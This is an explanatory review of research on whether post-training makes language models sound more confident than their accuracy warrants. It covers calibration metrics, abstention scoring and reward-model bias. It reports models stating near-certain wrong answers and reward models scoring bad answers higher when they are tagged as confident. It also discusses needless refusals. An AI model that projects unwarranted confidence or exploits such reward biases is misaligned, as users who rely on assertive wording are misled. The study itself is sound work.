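# Are language models trained to sound confident rather than to be competent? Evidence from open-weight and proprietary models

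## The claim, and what training does to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further, in part on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Critics argue that this further training rewards sounding sure more than being right. If they are correct, this matters in practice because users often can't check an answer on the spot and go by how it sounds.

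Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Tanzania, which is Dodoma, and it answers Dar es Salaam, the largest city. It might say "It's Dar es Salaam", "I'm certain it's Dar es Salaam", or "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Dar es Salaam". A grader who looks only at the city gives all three the same mark, but readers treat them differently. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people the opening words of replies to hard questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones. They relied on plain statements as often as emphatic ones, which suggests that an answer comes across as confident if it simply leaves out doubt.

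Zhou and colleagues tested how a reward model scores plain, emphatic and hedged wording. A reward model is a program that scores answers in imitation of human preferences, and its scores can be used to train an assistant. The researchers gave the model questions about capitals with only the opening words of a reply, so correctness could not affect the scores. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. This was a single reward model from 2023, and a bias in its scores does not establish that an assistant trained with it would be biased too.

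### Three parts of the claim

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes the strong form of the claim, that models trained on human ratings "learn to perform knowledge without possessing it". The paper is a philosophical argument and contains no new measurements. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) conclude more cautiously, from data, that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is warranted.

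Both versions bundle together claims that could come apart. To separate them, it helps to fix two terms. Displayed confidence is how sure an answer appears to its reader. Competence is how often the model gets the task right, measured separately from how it words its answers. The critics' claim then has three parts:

1. Training raises displayed confidence relative to accuracy. The test is to compare one model before and after a stage of training. Confidence that climbs faster than the share of right answers supports the claim, and a gap that stays put or narrows counts against it.
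2. It does so because the training signal pays for the display itself. Support would come from rewards that go up when the wording gets more assured and the answer stays the same, followed by a model that uses such wording more. Confidence that rises just as much when the reward ignores wording would count against it.
3. The display takes the place of gains in competence. This requires accuracy that stands still or falls while displayed confidence rises. If accuracy improves at the same stages, the claim is in trouble.

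The idea that display replaces competence is the easiest of these to check, and it holds up poorly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives accuracy figures for Tülu 3.1-8B, an openly documented assistant, at successive stages of its training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the model got 32.4% right before it became an assistant, 65.9% after training on example answers and 82.2% after training on preferences. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the figures were 41.5%, 60.4% and 63.8%. Some of the initial jump probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format, which is a shallow kind of competence, but that is a less plausible explanation for the further 16 points on GSM8K. One small model can't settle the matter for all models, but training plainly improved more than the way this one presented its answers.

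None of this rules out that training makes models overconfident, because a model can become more accurate and more overconfident at once. For example, a model might get 40 questions in 100 right with an average stated confidence of 50% before training, and 60 right with a stated confidence of 90% afterwards. Its overconfidence would have grown from 10 percentage points to 30, even though it got more questions right. A model can also be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its rate of right answers, without being especially good at anything. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

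### The stages of training

Developers usually train an assistant in a fixed order of stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The early stages produce a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Everything after that is called post-training, which took about 9 of the 56 days of training for the larger Olmo 3 model.

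In next-word prediction, a model is trained on a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main phase for Olmo 3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability *p* of the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*. If a phrase continues one way in 70% of cases and another way in 30%, probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3 give the lowest average penalty, so the objective rewards accurate probabilities over exaggerated ones. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not consistently respond to questions by answering them.

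*Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)* trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, written by people or by other models. The objective is still next-word prediction, so the model is trained to reproduce the example answers. It learns to reply in their format and tone, and it can copy their certainty on subjects where it lacks the knowledge to support it.

*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judge's verdict on which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those verdicts and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods produce a model whose answers resemble the ones that judges liked, whether they liked them for accuracy, length or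 an assured tone.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)* trains a model on problems whose final answer a program can check, typically in maths or coding. *RL-ARC* (2026) gives the standard reward as 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The trained model solves more such problems, but during training a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

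Of these stages, preference training is where a preference for a confident tone could most obviously enter. If rewarding a confident tone fully explained overconfidence, overconfidence should appear at this stage and be mostly absent from the others. Some results fit this pattern. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage built on Mistral-7B and reports that the base and SFT versions are better calibrated, while the DPO version is significantly miscalibrated. But the paper attributes this difference to the training objectives, not to tone. The next-word prediction objective reaches its best value when the model's probabilities are accurate, and the DPO objective lacks this property.

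*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on identical data: SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was the training answer, and the rejected one was either a wrong label or an empty string. No pair contrasted confident wording with hesitant wording. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, but reinforcement learning and DPO both degraded it. The pairs with an empty string did reward answering over silence, so a show of confidence was rewarded to some extent. Even so, it seems that overconfidence can grow without anyone preferring confident wording. People's preference for such wording may add to the effect, but it can't be assumed to be the cause in every case.

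### What counts as confidence

Researchers use "confidence" to mean several different things. One is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens and usually averaging them in some way so that long answers don't score lower merely because of their length. Another is the number that the model outputs when a user asks how confident it is, such as "80%". A third is the wording of the answer, including whether it contains hedges or emphasis. The fourth is whether the model answers at all or abstains with "I don't know".

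Displayed confidence covers the stated number, the wording and the choice to answer. It excludes token probabilities, which chat users normally never see. Excluding them is awkward because they are the easiest form of confidence to measure and much of the evidence rests on them. DeVilling gives a hypothetical example in which internal and displayed confidence differ. A model has an internal confidence of 70% on each of fifty trivia questions and gets thirty-five right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But every reply reads "The answer is X", so users get no warning about the fifteen wrong answers.

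The same training can increase a model's overconfidence in one form and reduce it in another. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLVR and tested it on five sets of problems. Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and their overconfidence score, computed from token probabilities, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. When they asked the model to state its confidence, the same score fell from 0.426 to 0.363, with a similar gain in accuracy.

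The critic's half of it is also less reliable than it looks. Ma and colleagues define their score as one component of the overall calibration error, so it can't exceed that error. But for token probabilities after training, they report a score of 0.362 and an overall error of only 0.248. Some step in the calculation must differ from the printed definition. The overall error had also fallen, from 0.311 before training.

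### Open-weight and proprietary models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, can be used only through a service run by its developer or a licensee. A developer can release a model's parameters without disclosing its training data or methods. Ettinger and colleagues call a model fully open when its developer also releases the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at different points in training.

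Checkpoints from different stages of training matter most for studying what training does to confidence. An outsider who has only the finished assistant can measure how overconfident it is but can't tell which stage made it so. Some open-weight models present the same problem. Qwen 3 32B is available for download, but Ettinger and colleagues note that its base model is not, so outsiders can't compare the two. *Answering in the User's Variety*, a paper from October 2026, drew on several families that do offer a series of public checkpoints, including OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. The largest of these models have 32 billion parameters, so applying their results to the biggest commercial systems requires a separate argument.

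*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such checkpoints to test Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 trivia questions at each stage of training. It counted the near-certain answers, meaning those whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length can't explain much of the difference between stages. The last column below is the ratio of the two before it.

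| Stage | Near-certain and right (% of questions) | Near-certain and wrong (% of questions) | Wrong share of near-certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13% |

Near-certain right answers nearly quadrupled, which suggests the model learned more than how to bluff. But near-certain wrong answers grew by a factor of almost 14, so near-certainty became a less reliable sign that an answer was right. The rise began with SFT, which is hard to reconcile with the good calibration that *Know When You're Wrong* reports after SFT. These results are based on token probabilities and don't directly measure how confident the wording is. The preprint also gives contradictory overall accuracy figures for other models, so its numbers warrant some caution until someone repeats the work.

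Researchers outside the developer can trace a model's stated confidence to its training documents only if the training data are open. Xia and colleagues did this for two OLMo 2 models, asking whether documents about the question at hand had more influence than documents that merely contained talk of confidence. They estimated influence by comparing the adjustments that each document and each answer would make to the model, which is a noisy method. For each case in which the generic documents had more influence, there were 0.78 cases in which the relevant ones did in the 13B model, and 1.42 in the 7B model. These opposite results don't support a general law.

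Outsiders depend on developers to report on the earlier training stages of proprietary models, and developers currently report very little. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 report compared calibration before and after post-training, but later releases dropped the practice. The Olmo 3 report also omits calibration, but anyone with the hardware can download the model's checkpoints and measure it.

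## How the gap between confidence and accuracy is measured

To test whether a stage of training made a model overconfident, researchers have to choose how to get confidence figures from the model and which formula to use to compare those figures with its right and wrong answers. Both choices affect the result, sometimes enough to reverse it.

### Three formulas

Suppose a model answers *N* questions and gives each answer a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

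Expected calibration error (ECE) is widely used. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of them, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers *n* in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |bin accuracy − bin confidence|

A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so an ECE of 0.30 could come from a model that is far too confident or not nearly confident enough. To detect overconfidence, researchers also need the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

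The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *z*)²

Lower Brier scores are again better. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, a model that reports *c* can expect a penalty of *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², or (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* equals *p*, so exaggerating confidence always raises the expected penalty. However, a bad Brier score can come from exaggeration, hard questions, or an inability to tell good answers from bad ones, and the score alone doesn't show which.

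AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that last ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, it can't detect overconfidence. A model that gives 99% confidence on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, although a reader would take both for near-certainty.

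Now take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, and compare three ways in which it could report its confidence.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 15% on 40 answers (6 right) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.875 |

Going from 90% on every answer to 60% on every answer removes the calibration error completely, but it doesn't help anyone find the 40 wrong answers. The mixed report does help with that. Its AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,836 pairs and ties in 528. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,836 + 264)/2,400, or 0.875. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about ECE with a simulation of 100,000 answers,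 in which a constant guess reached a perfect ECE with an AUROC no better than chance.

A decomposition that comes from weather forecasting separates what the Brier score mixes together:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is accuracy times one minus accuracy, which is 0.24 in all three rows. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, which is 0.09 for the constant 90% report and 0 for the other two. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between answers with different confidence. It is 0 for the constant reports and 0.135 for the mixed report, so the mixed report's score is 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.105.

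Real models show the same conflict between low ECE and useful confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models, comparing the confidence labels the models chose for their answers with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, after recalibration, the labels had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement was more informative, with twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The labels achieved their low ECE by staying close to the average accuracy of 28%.

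ECE also depends on the bins. Ghosh and colleagues tested a third signal, from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On the same data, its ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. Some researchers use bins of equal width, while others put the same number of answers in each bin. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) lists further variants, including one that averages squared gaps, which gives large gaps more weight. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

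Pooling tasks can hide calibration errors. If a model always says 70%, and gets 50% of the hard questions and 90% of an equal number of easy ones right, its pooled ECE is 0. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from around 2025 were overconfident on hard tasks and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, reports a low pooled error that hides differences between groups of tasks.

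### Why a more accurate model looks better calibrated

ECE can fall simply because a model gets more questions right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* for a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q*. If its accuracy is *a*, its ECE is |*a* − *q*| and its Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). If *q* is 90% and accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17, although the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

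*Know When You're Wrong* reports a case in which ECE and AUROC disagree. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correctly answered 96% of GSM8K maths problems and 73% of TriviaQA trivia questions. Its ECE was lower, and so better, on the maths (0.026 against 0.181), but its AUROC was higher, and so better, on the trivia (0.859 against 0.787).

Yang and colleagues propose three corrections. The first compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. The second reweights answers until the models have equal accuracy. To bring a model from 80% down to 60%, for example, it counts each right answer 0.75 times and each wrong one twice. The third has both models rate the same pool of candidate answers. The researchers used these corrections to compare small and large versions of open-weight models, and versions with and without extended reasoning. In about 72% of 120 comparisons,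 at least one correction overturned the ranking by ordinary ECE.

That figure probably overstates the problem, because reweighting introduces its own bias. A model that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated on the questions it faced, but reweighting the results so that accuracy is 60% makes it appear overconfident by 20 points. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the reweighting itself.

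The uncorrected signed gap is the right measure for testing whether training raises confidence relative to accuracy. When a model states 90% confidence, a user is better off if it is right 80% of the time than if it is right 60% of the time, whatever the reason. But a smaller gap doesn't establish that training made the model better at recognising its own errors, which AUROC measures more directly.

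### Counting refusals

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all need a confidence figure for every answer. If a model is free to decline, researchers can instead count how often it answers when it shouldn't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, use this formula:

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

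The denominator is the number of questions that the model didn't get fully right. Jackson and colleagues also report an index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Here are results for two invented models on 100 questions, with no partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
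| B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25% | 25 |

Model B appears less knowledgeable, yet it has a lower hallucination rate and a higher right-minus-wrong score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a similar contrast between two real models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate by the formula above is 99%, compared with 33% for the newer one.

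Whether B outscores A depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues subtract a full point for each, which puts B ahead, but they mention half a point as an option for a later version. At half a point, A would score 38.5 and B 32.5. B leads only if the penalty is more than about 0.77 points. I don't think any single penalty suits every use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title.

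The hallucination rate does not account for how much a model knows. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. Its right-minus-wrong score is also 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The rate can also be high for a model that makes few errors. A model with 80 right answers, 15 wrong and 5 declined makes as many errors as B, but its rate is 75% because the denominator includes only the 20 questions it did not answer correctly.

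Combining the measures doesn't remove the difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index that gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would score 5 of the 15 points, while A would score 6.4 and B 7.75. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each of accuracy, hallucination rate, and right answers minus wrong answers.

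Neither the hallucination rate nor right minus wrong shows whether a model would have been wrong on the questions it declined. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) includes a measure that does. Suppose B would have got 15 of its 45 declined questions right. Then a third of its refusals were needless, and it could have got 55 right if it had answered every question, almost as many as A. So accuracy on a test that permits refusals partly measures willingness to answer, and a low score doesn't always mean low competence.

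Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and a model without that instruction might decline to answer less often. Their grading rules also count a hedged guess as not attempted, for example when a reply begins by admitting ignorance and then suggests two names, one of them correct.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Token probabilities are the easiest form of confidence to measure, but many proprietary services withhold them. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) notes that asking a model to state its confidence as a number has become the most common method for models that researchers can't inspect.

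A model's measured confidence depends on how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices, which suggests that the formats do not measure one underlying confidence. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 27% of those when they had the option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so answering was worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds, and a model that acted on its stated confidence would have answered in all of those cases.

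These were models of at most 7 billion parameters from a single family, and larger ones may be steadier. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, using two slightly different wordings, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of answers. That was also an easier test, because both wordings used the same scale. The choice of scale can affect results, and *Rescaling confidence* found that a range of 0 to 20 worked better than the usual 0 to 100. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that models also round their confidence, mostly to multiples of 5%, which leaves fewer distinct levels than a percentage scale suggests.

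Verbal expressions of confidence, such as "probably", must be assigned numerical values before they can be compared with accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids some of the guesswork by offering models ten phrases with fixed ranges, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Phrases in ordinary replies have no such defined ranges. The method of assigning values can even determine the result in advance. Ghosh and colleagues at first assigned each label the measured accuracy of the answers that carried it, which makes any set of labels look calibrated. They noticed the circularity and switched to fixed values.

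Their experiment was also meant to compare a base model with the assistant built from it, but the base model used essentially only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". Their rules required at least three, so they could not make the comparison. This problem affects any test of what training does to stated confidence. Token probabilities are available in the same form from base models and assistants, which is one reason before-and-after studies rely on them so heavily.

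### An audit under five prompt variants

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using five variants of each prompt and 500 questions per combination. The variants changed the wording, the order of the instructions, the worked examples, the output format or the framing, but not the task. The main findings on confidence come from five of the models, all finished assistants.

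One study computed token confidence on multiple-choice questions in two ways that often go by the same name. The first takes the raw probability of the chosen letter as the model's first token. The second divides that probability by the total probability of all valid letters. If a model assigns 30% probability to "B", 3% to the other letters combined and the rest to words like "The", its raw confidence is 30% and its normalised confidence is 91%. Across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, switching between the two definitions changed expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. In the largest case, Mistral-7B classifying the sentiment of film reviews, ECE was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

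Scoring rules distorted the results even more. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, the five models averaged about 80% under the ordinary prompts. When one variant asked them to reason step by step before answering, the scoring program still looked for the answer at the start of the reply, found words like "Let" or "First", and marked most replies wrong. Average accuracy fell to 14%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. When the researchers extracted the final answers properly, it returned to between 76% and 81%. Comparing the models' confidence with the faulty scores would have wrongly shown about 65 points of overconfidence.

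The audit then compared token probabilities with stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE from token probabilities | ECE from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

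Mistral-7B is the second-best calibrated of the five models when measured by token probabilities, but the second worst when measured by stated confidence. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy for all five models. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than token probabilities, and sometimes better.

Under one wording of the film-review task, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies contained a confidence score that the program could read, compared with at least 94% under three other wordings. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination in which fewer than 80% of replies were readable. Averaging whatever scores were readable would have based the result on an unrepresentative sample.

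When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models still overstated their confidence on MMLU-Pro. The gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points for four of them. For Llama-3.2-3B it shrank from 60 points to 32, though the second figure comes from a single prompt variant. The finding that small assistants are overconfident on hard questions therefore looks solid, but the size of the gap and the ranking of the models are much less certain. The audit can't show whether training caused the overconfidence, because its main results don't include base models.

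### Calibrated numbers and flat assertions

DeVilling concludes that ECE and the Brier score "measure the wrong thing", based on his example of a calibrated model that states every trivia answer flatly. The mixed report in the first worked example shows how large the effect can be. It gives 90% on some answers and 15% on others, and its ECE is 0. But if the model omits these figures and states every answer flatly, a reader who takes each answer as certain has 100% confidence throughout, which gives an ECE and a Brier score of 0.40 each. Both scores are worse than if the model had reported 90% for every answer.

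The objection is therefore right that well-calibrated token probabilities don't prove that a model's answers convey the right amount of doubt. But it doesn't invalidate the formulas, which work with any confidence figure, including a rating of how confident a sentence sounds to readers. Researchers can therefore apply them to wording if they can code it reliably.

A model's confidence score can also help readers who never see it. If a service withholds every answer with a confidence below 50%, the same model gives 60 answers, 54 of them right, and declines 40, of which 6 would have been right. The number of right answers minus wrong answers rises from 20 to 48. *Know When You're Wrong* describes a practical version of this, a system that looked up documents only when the model's confidence was low. On TriviaQA, it achieved 95% of the possible accuracy gain with 58% of the lookups.

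This only works if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 60% on every answer and is right 60% of the time also has an ECE of 0, but no threshold improves its results. DeVilling's own remedy, matching the wording to the confidence, has the same limit. It uses a direct statement above 90%, a qualified one between 60% and 80%, and open doubt below 60%. The model that always gives 60% would qualify all 100 answers in the same way, so readers couldn't tell which 40 were wrong.

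## How human ratings and reward models come to favour confident answers

In preference training, a bias towards confident wording could come from the people who choose between answers, from how the reward model generalises from their choices, or from both.

### From a choice to a score

Developers usually make a reward model out of a fine-tuned language model. They replace its last layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the reward *R*. For each prompt *x* with a chosen and a rejected answer, the loss is:

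Loss = −log σ(*R*(*x*, chosen) − *R*(*x*, rejected)), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater would pick the first answer. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs.

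This formula uses only the rater's choice between two answers. It has no term for whether either answer is true, so the reward model learns any feature of the text that helps to predict the choice. Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in a hedge, and they choose the unhedged one in a share *p* of cases. The loss is lowest when the unhedged answer's score exceeds the hedged one's by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0.41 if *p* is 60% and 2.2 if it is 90%. A mild preference among raters should therefore produce a small gap in the scores. But the reward model also applies that gap to answers no rater has seen, including those where the doubt is justified.

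### What raters choose

DeVilling argues that raters often pick a confident answer with a slight error over an accurate one that hedges. Zhou and colleagues found a milder pattern in four preference datasets that went into a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Raters penalised hedging but didn't favour emphatic wording over plain text. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common among the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text, and hedged text 8% less often than emphatic text.

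Raters may penalise answers that express doubt for their quality rather than their tone. Writers and models tend to hedge when they know less, so a rater who rejects the weaker answer will often reject the hedged one. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change an answer's tone deliberately while keeping its content the same.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and another rated the texts' overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

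The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. This suggests that raters both like an assertive tone for its own sake and take it as a sign that the content is more accurate, so asking them to put accuracy first wouldn't fully solve the problem.

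Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality ratings (0.68). Hosking and colleagues do not determine which causes the other, since a good answer may come across as more assertive. Cautious answers got the worst ratings, while assertive ones did only slightly better than ordinary ones, which fits the pattern in Zhou's data. Refusals may explain some of the low ratings, because the instruction to be cautious raised the share of answers that declined the request from 3.5% to 24%.

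A separate analysis of what drives the ratings found that refusals lowered scores more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors. Crowdworkers also agreed far more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Noticing a refusal takes much less work than finding a factual error. The study's main weakness is that its benchmark for true errors came from the researchers, who knew what they were testing for.

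### From mild raters to a harsh reward model

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model, which scored plain wording highest, then emphatic, then hedged. This order matches the raters' choices, but the model's gap between plain and hedged wording is much larger than those choices support. The gap is 5.89 points, which by the formula above implies that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. In the datasets behind the reward model, raters chose hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. Even if that means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, the matching gap would be about 0.18 points.

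Much of the difference probably comes from the artificial test, which gave the reward model only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", without the capital city. A hedge with nothing after it looks a lot like a refusal, which raters mark down heavily. The scores are therefore good evidence that this reward model penalised hedging, but a poor guide to how much a hedge would lower a complete answer's score.

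If such scores shape an assistant, we would expect it to rarely express doubt unless asked. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023: GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any wording about how certain the model was. When the prompt asked for such wording, 65% did. Averaged over all prompts except the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained words expressing certainty and 14% contained hedges. Six of the nine models used significantly more certainty words than hedges, while Claude Instant and the smallest Llama 2 used more hedges.

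Answers with certainty words were wrong less often than hedged ones, but the error rate was still 47% on average, compared with 68% for hedged answers. All nine models are now old, so the 47% can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

Zhou and colleagues also compared three members of the GPT-3 family. The base model and the fine-tuned one produced more hedges than certainty words, and the one trained with RLHF did the opposite. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way, but the chat versions had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

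In the user experiment described earlier, people relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones. The researchers then tested how misplaced confidence affects people over time. Three further groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of a game in which they saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

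One group always saw emphatic wording on right answers and hedges on wrong ones, and made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five wrong answers with emphatic wording among the first 20. They decided correctly in 76% of those early rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, although the wording was fully reliable by then. A third group saw five right answers with hedges instead, and decided correctly in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. Emphatic wrong answers therefore harmed later decisions more than hedged right answers did. The participants were all in the United States and answered only questions about capitals, so the exact figures may not hold for other tasks.

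### The same answer with two confidence scores

Showing that a reward model favours displayed confidence itself requires an experiment that keeps the answer fixed. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took existing answers from RewardBench, a collection of paired good and bad answers for testing reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to the end. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3. An instruction at the start explained the scale.

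All the reward models tested tended to give a higher score to the version of an answer with high confidence. This is reasonable for good answers, but the models did it for bad ones too. When the good answer was tagged with low confidence and the bad one with high confidence, the reward models scored the bad answer higher much more often than they did without the tags. A model trained with DPO, which can also be used to score answers, showed the same bias.

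This is direct evidence for the second part of the critics' claim, that the training signal rewards expressed confidence. In ordinary rating data, a confident answer may score higher because it is better, but here the two versions had the same content, so only the confidence tag could have caused the difference in reward.

The bias must also carry over to the model trained on the reward. Leng and colleagues first compared public models before and after preference training, one pair trained with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. The models' stated confidence was spread over a range of values before this training and concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards. This is consistent with the bias carrying over but doesn't prove it, because preference training changes many things at once.

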